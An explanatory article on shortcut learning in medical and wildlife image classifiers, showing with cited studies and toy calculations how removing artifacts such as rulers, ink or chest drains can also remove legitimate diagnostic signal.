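# What a model loses when a shortcut concept is removed: damage to legitimate signal

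## What does it mean to remove a shortcut concept from a model?

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a machine learning model gets the right answers on its training data by using a feature that merely happened to accompany those answers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects examples, including an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of the lungs. Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans effect", the latter after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from the people around it. The model works until it meets data in which the feature and the answer no longer occur together.

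Engineers have many ways to stop a model from using such a feature. But the feature is often mixed with evidence the model should use, so a correction can remove some of that evidence too.

A shortcut concept is a feature that a person can recognise and that a model uses because it correlated with the label in training, though the correlation may not hold in deployment. It is an artifact if the data collection process introduced it, as with an ink mark or a timestamp. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Under its definitions, a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A dataset can therefore be full of spurious correlations that a particular model doesn't use, and then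 there is no shortcut to remove from that model.

### A skin-lesion classifier and a ruler

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on photographs of skin lesions, each labeled "melanoma" or "benign". Some of the photographs show a small ruler beside the lesion. According to *CAMEO* (2026), clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside melanomas. The network therefore learns to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma.

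This is close to real cases. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues found that networks they had trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images, used the rulers, band-aids and skin markers in the images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a single neuron in a melanoma model that encoded a measurement scale bar.

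Dermatologists use the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution. These features are legitimate signal here, meaning they bear on the label and the model may rely on them where it will be used. The setting matters because nobody can tell from the training data alone which correlations are legitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide and found that very few applied a formal causal test. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a human would use it and whether it was socially harmful.

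Legitimate signal need not cause the disease, either. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of swelling, which could help a model predict the severity of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis. The objection to the ruler is practical, since the hospital may send its model to a clinic where nobody uses rulers, or where everybody does. *ICON decomposition* (2026) treats it as common for a correlation in the training data to be absent where the model is used.

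### Activations, directions and probes

A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values, x. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Choosing one layer, usually a late one, splits the network into two parts. A feature extractor g turns the photograph into a vector of that layer's activations, a = g(x), with one entry per neuron. A head h turns that vector into a score for melanoma, so the whole classifier is h(g(x)). Every photograph corresponds to a point in the space of possible activations.

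Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to find a human concept in that space. For the ruler, one collects photographs with and without a ruler, runs both sets through g, and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting activations. The classifier's boundary is flat, w·a + b = 0, and the vector w perpendicular to it is the concept direction for "ruler", which they call a concept activation vector (CAV). Moving a point along this direction makes it more like the activations of a ruler photograph. To test whether the diagnosis depends on the ruler, one takes a tiny step from a in that direction and checks whether the melanoma score changes. The rate of change is the directional derivative ∇h(a)·v, where v is w scaled to length one.

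The direction depends on the examples used to find it. If most of the photographs with rulers show melanomas and most of those without show harmless moles, a boundary between the two sets will also partly separate melanomas from moles, so the ruler direction will also contain evidence about the disease. Delzer and Bender therefore advise taking both sets from one class, for instance melanomas with rulers and melanomas without.

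A probe is almost the same device with a different purpose. Researchers train a simple classifier on the activations of a finished network to test whether a concept can be read from them, and they care more about its accuracy than its weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear kind. A probe that reliably detects rulers shows that the activations contain information about rulers, but not that the network uses that information in its diagnosis. Current surveys such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still include this caution.

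A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports, but a probe with extra nonlinear layers may succeed where a linear one fails. Erasing a concept therefore means changing a representation so that a given class of predictors, usually linear ones, can no longer predict the concept from it. After linear erasure, a more flexible classifier might still detect the ruler, and the head h is such a classifier if it is several layers deep.

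### Where a correction can act

A correction is any change to data, training, weights or activations that is meant to stop a model from using a shortcut concept, such as a ruler in a diagnostic image.

The most obvious place to remove the shortcut is in the photographs. One can crop the ruler out, mask it, or have a generative model paint skin over it. One can also leave the rulers in and break their link with the diagnosis by making them equally common among moles and melanomas. This requires collecting or synthesising the missing combinations, or giving the rare ones more weight in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) groups these as data-centric techniques. They affect the network only when it is trained on the changed data. They can also remove legitimate signal, since a mask over the ruler can hide the edge of the lesion.

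A correction can also act on the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this number. The correction adds a second term, making the total prediction error + λ × penalty, where the penalty grows with the network's use of the ruler and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Pahde and colleagues apply to skin lesions, uses a mask to mark the artifact's pixels in each image. Its penalty measures how strongly the prediction error would respond to small changes in those pixels. Other penalties act inside the network, and Delzer and Bender review one that discourages sensitivity along the artifact's concept direction. The rulers stay in the photographs, but training now pushes the network to respond to them less.

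Retraining takes data and computing time that the owner of a finished model may not have. The third option is to edit the activations while the model runs. A step between g and h resets the activation vector's component along the ruler direction to its average value for photographs without rulers, and the head makes its diagnosis from the edited vector. Delzer and Bender point out that the best-known version of this step applies to every photograph, whether or not it shows a ruler. It leaves clean samples (inputs without the artifact) intact only if the useful features lie roughly at right angles to the ruler direction.

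Finally, some models have a named entry for each concept. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people can understand, then predicts the label from that list alone. A version for skin lesions might list an irregular border, a blue-white veil and, if the model finds its own concepts in the data, a ruler, which an expert can then delete. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The remaining concepts may partly encode the ruler, so it still influences the prediction, or the model may have relied on the ruler so heavily that it performs badly without it. The paper's remedy is to retrain the model after the deletion. An engineer can try something similar on an ordinary network by switching off one neuron, such as the scale-bar neuron above, although nobody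 designed that neuron to hold a single concept.

### Intended loss and collateral loss

After any of these corrections, the classifier may make new mistakes, which can reflect two kinds of loss. Intended loss is accuracy that the model had only because the shortcut happened to point to the right answer. Collateral loss is legitimate signal that the correction destroys along with the shortcut. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "collateral damage" and illustrates it with a horse detector that relies on hurdles. Suppressing "hurdle" can also weaken "stripes", which the model needs to tell zebras from horses.

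A toy version of the skin classifier shows the difference. Suppose it adds up points for features in a photograph and reports melanoma at three points or more. One melanoma is small and has an irregular border, with a ruler beside it. Another has an irregular border and a large diameter, but no ruler. One engineer corrects the classifier by removing only the ruler points, while another estimates the ruler direction badly and removes the diameter points by mistake.

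| | Border | Diameter | Ruler | Before correction | Ruler points removed | Diameter points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4, caught | 2, missed | 4, caught |
| Melanoma without ruler | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4, caught | 4, caught | 2, missed |

Each correction makes the classifier miss one melanoma it used to catch. In a test set of a thousand photographs, each would lower accuracy by the same tenth of a percentage point. The miss in the first row is intended loss, because the lesion alone never had enough points and the ruler made up the difference. The second row shows collateral loss. That photograph had no ruler, so the classifier had caught the melanoma by its medical features. The second engineer has also left the shortcut in place.

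A correction can remove legitimate signal without lowering overall accuracy. If we add two harmless moles to the pair of melanomas, each with a slightly ragged border worth one point and a ruler worth two, the uncorrected classifier calls both moles melanoma and gets two of the four photographs right. A correction that removes both the ruler and the diameter classifies both moles correctly but misses both melanomas, so the score is still two out of four.

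Real test sets make the comparison harder because, as Delzer and Bender note, they often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Melanomas with rulers are then common and moles with rulers rare, so the test shows many of the intended losses and few of the gains, and a good correction can look like a bad one. Sorting the photographs by diagnosis and by whether a ruler is present helps. New misses among the melanomas without rulers are a reason to suspect collateral loss.

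Whether a photograph contains a ruler does not determine whether a loss is intended or collateral. A classifier may also count the absence of a ruler as evidence that a lesion is benign. If it classified a doubtful mole correctly for that reason and the correction turns the result into an error, the loss is intended. A melanoma photographed with a ruler can lose points for its border as well as for the ruler, which makes the damage partly collateral. Collateral loss need not produce an error. A melanoma with six points of medical evidence can lose two and stay above the threshold, but with less margin if a later photograph is blurred.

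### Entanglement in the world, the dataset and the network

Collateral loss arises because the shortcut and the legitimate signal are entangled, meaning that they overlap. This overlap can exist outside the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would link the bird to its background. If all the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do, that link comes from how the dataset was collected. The link between rulers and melanoma has both sources. Doctors tend to measure suspicious lesions, but the strength of the link in a given archive also depends on which clinics sent in their pictures.

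Entanglement inside the network means that two concepts share internal directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) measure it by the cosine of the angle between two concept directions, which is zero if they are at right angles and close to one if they nearly coincide. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, "beard" and "necktie" often occur together in pictures of men, and their computed directions overlap even though the two look nothing alike. In the skin classifier, "ruler" and "large diameter" could also overlap.

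What a correction can achieve depends on where the overlap is. Rebalancing an archive can remove a correlation that sampling created, but a network already trained on the old archive will keep its overlapping directions until someone retrains it or edits its activations. If doctors measure worrying lesions more often than others, even a new, carefully drawn sample from the same clinics will contain the correlation again.

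## Why do rulers, backgrounds and other artifacts carry real information?

A ruler is not a symptom, but it can still change the odds that the lesion beside it is a melanoma. Suppose that 40% of the melanoma photographs in an archive show a ruler and only 20% of the benign ones do. Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing one:

odds of melanoma with a ruler = odds before × P(ruler | melanoma) / P(ruler | benign)

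The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If one photograph in five shows a melanoma, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1 to 2, which is a probability of one in three. An artifact carries information about the label whenever the likelihood ratio differs from one.

A classifier also has the image of the lesion, so the relevant ratio is the one among lesions that look alike. If doctors chose which lesions to measure purely from what the photograph shows, that ratio would be one, and a model that used all the diagnostic information in the lesion's image would gain nothing from the ruler. Real models miss some of that information, so the ruler would still help them. Doctors also know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show.

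An artifact can carry information in four ways. A clinician may measure or ink a lesion because it looks dangerous, so the artifact reflects an expert's suspicion. The artifact may provide a measurement, as a ruler does by showing the scale of the picture. It may share a cause with the label, as a pond does with the duck swimming on it. Or it may follow from the label, like the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The likelihood ratio can be equally high in all four cases, but they differ in how reliably it holds in another hospital or forest.

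### The ISIC archive

Much of the evidence about skin artifacts comes from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). According to *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019), the archive then held more than 23,000 images from clinical centres in several countries, taken with many different devices. Its organisers have used it since 2016 for a yearly contest in automated diagnosis. One subset from the 2018 contest is especially useful for studying artifacts because every image comes with an outline of the lesion. It has 2,594 close-ups of melanomas, ordinary moles (nevi) and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The training set for the 2019 contest had 25,331 images.

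The archive contains a much higher proportion of melanomas than is found among people's moles, because melanomas are so rare that a network would learn little from a collection with the true proportions. Combining pictures from different clinics can also add correlations. For instance, if one clinic sent in mostly melanomas and its camera darkened the corners of its pictures, dark corners would be correlated with melanoma in the archive.

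Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, checked the 2,594 images by hand and noted seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy, so a network that relied on rulers alone would do badly on this subset. This casts doubt on the well-known story, repeated in Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, of a skin-cancer network that was really detecting rulers. A network might instead combine many weak cues. Bissoto and his co-authors think the main sources of bias are more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that networks can detect but people can't see.

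### Ink as a sign of suspicion

Besides a lesion's appearance, dermatologists consider other evidence when diagnosing it, including whether it is growing, itching, bleeding or painful, where it is on the body, and the patient's age and sex. If a dermatologist inks a mole because the patient says it has doubled in size since spring, the ink carries information about growth that a single photograph of the mole could not, and a correction that removes the ink also removes that information.

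The information an artifact carries can be fairly weak. In one test set of skin photographs, ink marks appeared on 28% of the malignant lesions and 19.3% of the benign ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.45, so an ink mark would raise a 20% probability of malignancy to roughly 27%.

How informative ink is also depends on a clinic's habits. If a clinic inks every lesion before photographing it, ink is equally common among melanomas and moles, and the ratio of the two frequencies falls to one. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) in effect reproduced this condition in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with marks from a violet surgical pen. They gave both sets to a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device.

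Without ink on the skin, the device detected 22 of the 23 melanomas and correctly classified 90 of the 107 moles as benign. With ink, it detected all 23 melanomas but classified only 49 moles as benign. The lesions were the same, so the ink caused the 41 additional false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared more often beside melanomas than beside moles in the training images.

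The ink affected the device's ranking of the lesions much less. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. If it had raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed. The fixed threshold above which the device reports melanoma failed because the scores had shifted.

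The team also cropped the photographs tightly around the lesion to remove the ink. The device then detected every melanoma and correctly classified 104 of the 107 moles as benign, better than on the original unmarked photographs. So in this test the device needed little from the surrounding skin. But cropping also makes the lesion larger in the frame, which could have helped by itself, and with only 23 melanomas, the improvement in sensitivity came from a single patient.

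In the ISIC 2019 images, the association is reversed. Bareeva and colleagues found that skin markings go with ordinary moles and benign keratoses, and band-aids with ordinary moles. A network trained on those images could learn to treat ink as a sign that a lesion is benign. Removing the ink concept would then make it misclassify some inked moles that it had correctly called benign, while a network that associates ink with cancer would miss some inked melanomas. An engineer therefore can't assume from the clinical explanation which patients a correction will affect. Bareeva and colleagues also found that bright reflections go with benign keratoses. This correlation has no obvious clinical explanation and may be informative only within the ISIC archive.

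### What a ruler can measure

The D in the ABCDE rule stands for diameter, and melanomas usually start at more than 6 millimetres across. The trade magazine Plastic Surgery Practice reports that treatment recommendations also depend on lesion size, and that measuring with a ruler is significantly more accurate than estimating by eye.

A photograph alone does not show a lesion's size in millimetres. Bissoto and colleagues shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, and they note that the photographers followed no guidelines to keep lesion sizes comparable. A lesion 150 pixels wide could be a small mole photographed from nearby or a large one photographed from further away. But if the picture includes a ruler whose millimetre marks are 20 pixels apart, the lesion is 150 / 20 = 7.5 millimetres wide, which is above the usual limit.

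The ruler also preserves information about lesion size during training. Engineers commonly crop and enlarge training images at random so that the network sees more variety. If a crop keeps three quarters of the picture's area and is enlarged to the original size, the lesion looks about 15% wider, so a lesion of 5.5 millimetres looks like one of 6.3. The gaps between the ruler marks widen by the same 15%, so the ratio between lesion and ruler stays correct. Painting over the ruler would remove the only reliable scale in the image.

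Whether networks use rulers this way is a separate question. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. A commercial network classified each lesion without a bar and with each of six bars, for a total of 910 images. Without a bar, it correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the six bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, while the share of melanomas detected hardly changed.

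With the worst bar, the network classified every mole as a melanoma. A network that used the bar to measure lesions should have raised its scores for large moles and lowered them for small ones, provided the added bars had the correct scale. Two of the bars caused no significant loss of specificity, which suggests that the network was reacting to the appearance of particular bars. Removing that response would probably not have removed any information about diameter. Both Winkler experiments tested commercial software that is now at least five years old, so the error rates are out of date, but the method would work just as well on a current product.

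Lead markers in X-rays are a better candidate for an artifact that a model uses as a measuring tool. Bareeva and colleagues mention models that estimate the age of a child's bones from X-rays and exploit the size of these markers in the image. They attribute the correlation between marker size and age to how the data were processed. The processing might, for example, enlarge small hands to fill the frame. A marker of fixed physical size would grow along with the hand, so a large marker would indicate a small hand and probably a young child. Hand size is real evidence about age, and after the resizing the marker may be the clearest trace of it left in the image.

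### How much information lies outside the lesion?

The ink and scale bar experiments changed one artifact at a time. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues instead hid the lesion and measured how well a network could do without it. They blacked out the inside of each lesion but kept its outline, then covered the outline with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the picture. They trained and tested a network on each version, using ten random splits of the data. As a check, they also trained one on completely black images, which did no better than chance.

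In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the surroundings erased as well. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the average pixel at that position in the training images. Both sets of results, for training and testing on ISIC, are AUCs in per cent:

| What happened to the lesion | Surroundings kept | Surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 86.3 | 81.5 |
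| Blacked out, outline kept | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Covered by a box | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| Covered by a box over about 70% of the picture | 71.1 | 59.8 |

The 71.1 in the bottom row was the most surprising result. Almost everything a dermatologist would look at was gone, yet the network did better than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had reached in a separate study. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on this archive's peculiarities.

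Some legitimate signal also survived the masking. The large box had a minimum size but expanded to cover bigger lesions, so the network could still recognise the largest ones. The box also followed the lesion's position in the frame. This may explain why the score stayed above 50 even after the researchers had replaced the surroundings too. In the row above, the input was little more than a black rectangle on a uniform background, and the network still reached 67.0. The rectangle's dimensions show roughly how wide and tall the lesion is in the picture.

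Replacing the surroundings lowered AUC by 4.8 points when the lesion was visible and by 10 or 11 points when a box covered it. Drops from different starting AUCs are not strictly comparable, but we would expect this pattern if the lesion and its surroundings carried some of the same information, because the surrounding skin would then add less when the lesion was visible. The loss from removing an artifact therefore depends on what else is visible in the image, and the same correction could do more harm on blurred photographs than on sharp ones.

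It is harder to determine whether the 4.8 points came from artifacts or from medical evidence. The area outside the lesion includes rulers and ink, but also skin, which Bissoto and colleagues warn may provide legitimate context. The skin shows blood vessels and sometimes which part of the body was photographed. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Deep Learning Applications for Histological Assessment of Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that physicians also compare a lesion with the patient's other moles, and a neighbouring mole may be in the frame.

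Testing on a second collection should help, because artifacts peculiar to ISIC should be useless there. Bissoto and colleagues used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. Erasing the surroundings of the lesions lowered the AUC from 83.5 to 77.1, a larger loss than on ISIC. The surroundings may contain real medical evidence, or the two collections may share some artifacts. The Atlas also had no lesion outlines, so a program drew them, and wherever it drew one too tightly, the erasure would have removed part of the lesion.

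More careful masks do not settle the question. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) used masks that preserved the lesion's shape and found that they did not improve accuracy over networks given no clinically meaningful information. It stresses that good outlines are essential and reports that its own outlining program partly or wholly failed on a few images.

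Bissoto and colleagues also tried to remove the seven artifacts from inside the network. They used Learning Not to Learn, which attaches an extra classifier for each artifact to the network's internal features. Each classifier learns to detect its artifact, but the sign of the training signal it sends back to the shared features is reversed, which makes them worse at representing the artifact. To test this, they built what they call a trap set, where the artifacts were strongly associated with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing, so a network that relied on them would fail.

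An uncorrected 18-layer network scored 44.7 on the trap, worse than guessing. Learning Not to Learn raised this to 51.4, and erasing the surroundings raised it to 62.4. On the ordinary Atlas images, where the uncorrected network scored 72.2, Learning Not to Learn raised the score to 76.0, but erasing the surroundings lowered it to 70.5. For a larger network, erasing the surroundings raised the trap score by about 3 points and lowered the Atlas score by about 6.

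The correction that best protected the small network against misleading artifacts was also the one that lowered its score on outside data. That drop of 1.7 points is within the variation between runs, but the larger network's drop is not. Some of that loss may be legitimate signal, though the earlier doubts about the automatic outlines apply here too. Erasing the surroundings also left some artifacts in place, since hairs, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion.

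### Habitats and camera sites

In animal photographs, the habitat affects both the label and the background. A marsh provides food and nesting places for some bird species but not others, and its reeds appear in the photograph. Although the reeds aren't part of the bird, they make some identifications more likely, which is why field guides include range maps and notes on habitat.

Suppose two species look alike and one is nine times as common in reedbeds as the other. If a blurred photograph taken in a reedbed fits both equally well, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the more common species. If a sharp photograph shows a beak that favours the other species by 99 to 1, the reeds reduce those odds to 11 to 1, which still favours the correct species. Habitat, weighted correctly, is therefore most useful when the animal is hard to see, and it seldom overrules a clear view. It becomes a problem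 when a network gives it far more weight than these odds justify.

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, is built on the opposite premise, that the background carries no real information about the bird. It consists of pictures of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. In the training data, 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water and 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds are on land, a 95% match for both types. In the validation data, each type is split evenly between land and water, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the background. In a real marsh, the same model would be discarding evidence. A good score on Waterbirds shows that a correction has stopped a network from using the background, but it doesn't measure how much useful information the network would lose where habitat matters.

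Backgrounds can also identify the exact place where a camera stood. Ecologists often fix a camera to a tree and let passing animals trigger it, so the same rock or fence post appears in thousands of pictures. If a camera stands beside a fox den and nine in ten of its pictures show a fox, a network could learn to associate foxes with both dry scrub at night and a particular rock. Only the first association would be useful at a new camera in similar country, because the rock would not be there.

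Both cues raise accuracy as long as the test pictures come from the same camera as the training pictures. Telling them apart requires testing on pictures from cameras that weren't used for the training data. The rock is still useful if the network will only ever work at the den, but it would become misleading as soon as the foxes moved.

Blurring out the background removes the scrub together with the rock. The habitat information doesn't have to come from the pixels, however, because most wildlife pictures come with a place and a date. A system can score the species from the animal's appearance, x, and combine this with how common each species is at the place, l:

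P(species | x, l) ∝ P(species | x) × P(species | l) / P(species)

The division prevents the overall frequency of each species from being counted twice. The formula assumes that, once the species is known, the picture and the location provide independent evidence. A network that has learned to use the background breaks this assumption, because the reeds in the picture and the location both indicate the same habitat, which is then counted twice. In this case, removing the background from the image model could make the whole system more accurate, as long as the location supplies the habitat information instead.

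### A chest drain comes after the diagnosis

Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is clearly visible on an X-ray and is strong evidence that someone has already diagnosed a pneumothorax.

This is common in CXR-14, a public collection of chest X-rays. In one validation set drawn from it, 504 images show a pneumothorax, and 300 of those patients have a drain. The other 10,714 images show no pneumothorax, and none of them is known to show a drain. According to these records, if a network reported a pneumothorax whenever it detected a drain, every pneumothorax it reported on that basis would be correct.

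The ink in Winkler's experiment caused false alarms, but the drain causes missed diagnoses, because a network that can recognise 300 of the 504 cases by a plastic tube gains less in training from learning the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Networks trained on this collection do much worse on X-rays without a drain, including those of patients whose doctors haven't found the collapsed lung yet, for whom an automated warning would be most useful. Whether the network should ignore the drain altogether is a separate question from whether it can detect a collapsed lung without it.

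The missing group also makes the drain difficult to correct for, because rebalancing the data would require X-rays labelled as showing a drain but no pneumothorax, and the dataset has none. Annotators recorded drains only on the X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, so nobody has labelled the other 10,714 images for them. Some of those images may well show a drain, because a tube often stays in for a while after the lung has re-expanded, and doctors also use drains to remove fluid.

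## How does deleting one concept damage others inside the network?

If a dataset lacks the combinations that rebalancing needs, as with the chest drains, an engineer can edit the activations of the finished network instead. The best-known edit of this kind is Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It replaces the activation vector a of every image with

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z⁻)

where v is the artifact's concept direction, scaled to length one, and z⁻ is the mean activation vector of the clean samples.

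The part in brackets is the difference between this image and the average clean one. Multiplying it by vᵀ gives the size of that difference along the artifact direction as a single number. Multiplying that number by v turns it back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from a. Every image then has the clean average as its value along v, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula as the smallest change to a that achieves this.

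P-ClArC assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves its activations along v, and that nothing else does, because the network encodes all other concepts at right angles to v. Clean images would then all have the same value along v, and the formula would leave them unchanged. But if other concepts also move activations along v, the formula removes some of their signal too.

### A direction that is 37 degrees off

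A hypothetical skin classifier has only two activations. Axis 1 measures how irregular the lesion's border is, and axis 2 measures how strongly a ruler appears. Both are measured relative to the average clean photograph, so z⁻ = (0, 0). The head adds the two values and predicts melanoma if the sum is 1 or more. The true ruler direction is (0, 1), but rulers tend to accompany irregular lesions in the engineer's sample, so the estimated direction is v = (0.6, 0.8).

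A benign lesion with a ruler sits at (0, 2) and scores 2, which is a false alarm. Its value along v is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The correction therefore subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28), which leaves (−0.96, 0.72) and a score of −0.24, so the false alarm is gone.

A melanoma photographed without a ruler is at (2, 0) and also scores 2. Its value along v is still 1.2, so the correction subtracts (0.72, 0.96). The score falls to 0.32, and the classifier misses the melanoma.

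| Photograph | Activations | Score before | After, with v = (0.6, 0.8) | After, with v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion with ruler | (0, 2) | 2, false alarm | −0.24, correct | 0, correct |
| Melanoma without ruler | (2, 0) | 2, caught | 0.32, missed | 2, caught |
| Melanoma with ruler | (2, 2) | 4, caught | 0.08, missed | 2, caught |

Multiplying out the formula gives the classifier's new score, 0.16 × border − 0.12 × ruler. Before the correction, it was border + ruler. The border has lost 84% of its weight, and the ruler still affects the diagnosis but now counts slightly against melanoma. An engineer who tested the correction only on benign lesions with rulers would notice neither problem.

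The damage depends on how far the estimated ruler direction is from the true one. Here the error is about 37 degrees. If it were 10 degrees, the border would keep four fifths of its weight. The melanoma without a ruler would stay above the threshold until the error passed 22.5 degrees.

Bareeva and colleagues built a similar toy case in three dimensions, with two artifacts that occur in only one of two classes. P-ClArC pushed many points of the other class across the decision boundary, though none of them had an artifact.

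### Why a ruler detector also responds to the lesion

If v comes from a linear classifier trained to detect rulers, and rulers accompany melanomas in the training sample, the classifier can use an irregular border to predict a ruler. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that uses a cow's horns to predict a grassy background. Deleting that classifier's direction removes information about the horns as well as the grass.

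This can continue even when the artifact is so easy to detect that other evidence can't improve accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume conditions that favour a clean probe, in which the network stores the concept and the main task in separate activations and the concept's own activations predict it perfectly.

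Their argument depends on the margin, the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. Some linear classifiers maximise the margin directly. Logistic regression, the other common choice, approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. Suppose the nearest examples also differ in a main-task feature. Tilting the boundary slightly towards that feature moves all of them further from it. Other examples may move closer, but they started far enough away that the margin still grows. The boundary with the largest margin is therefore tilted towards the main-task feature.

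Four training photographs are enough to show this. The axes are again border and ruler, but zero is now the midpoint of the training set, which doesn't change the direction.

| Photograph | Activations | Distance from boundary, ruler only | Distance, direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint ruler, irregular border | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Clear ruler, smooth border | (−1, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
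| No ruler but ruler-like hairs, smooth border | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| No ruler, irregular border | (1, −2.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Both boundaries classify all four photographs correctly. The ruler-only boundary has a margin of 1, while the tilted one has a margin of 1.4, the largest possible here. Training for the largest margin therefore produces the same bad direction as in the previous example. This happens even though the set is balanced, with an irregular border in one of the two photographs with rulers and one of the two without. Border and ruler are correlated only among the two photographs that are hardest to classify. Equal counts in the sample therefore don't guarantee a clean direction.

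An engineer can also compute a direction without a boundary, in effect by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. This method has the same problem, because if rulers accompany irregular lesions, the two averages reflect differences in the lesions' borders as well as the presence of rulers. Erogullari and colleagues used this method when they found overlapping directions for beards and neckties. Several groups have proposed cleaner estimates, for instance by fitting the artifact and main-task directions together and forcing them to be at right angles.

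### How repeated removal compounds the damage

A network may encode a concept along many directions, so the concept often remains detectable after one is deleted. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes these directions one at a time. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, then sets every activation vector's component along the classifier's weights to zero. The vectors then lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weights contribute nothing to the score. INLP trains a new classifier on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common answer.

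Repeating INLP does remove more of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and tried to delete whether a word had male or female associations. After they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", a linear classifier still recovered the association with 80.7% accuracy. With INLP instead, its accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0% after 35 rounds.

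For a concept with two values, each round deletes one dimension. If a round's detector also responds to main-task features, that round deletes some of those too. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round does harm that later rounds cannot repair.

In the two-axis classifier, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves only one number for each photograph, 0.8 × border − 0.6 × ruler. An engineer can retrain the head to give this number more weight, but no head can separate the border from the ruler. A new detector can still use the number to tell correctly whether a ruler is present in three of the four training photographs, so INLP runs a second round and deletes it too. Every photograph then has identical activations, so the classifier can only guess.

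Real networks have far more dimensions, but INLP's stopping rule causes the same problem there. If melanoma and rulers occur together in the data, any activation that indicates melanoma also predicts rulers better than chance, so INLP continues as long as that activation survives. Kumar and colleagues show that each round shortens the activation vectors if it finds a direction that earlier rounds have not covered, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats the criticism and proposes a nonlinear probe to avoid the shrinkage.

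### Removing a concept from models that never used it

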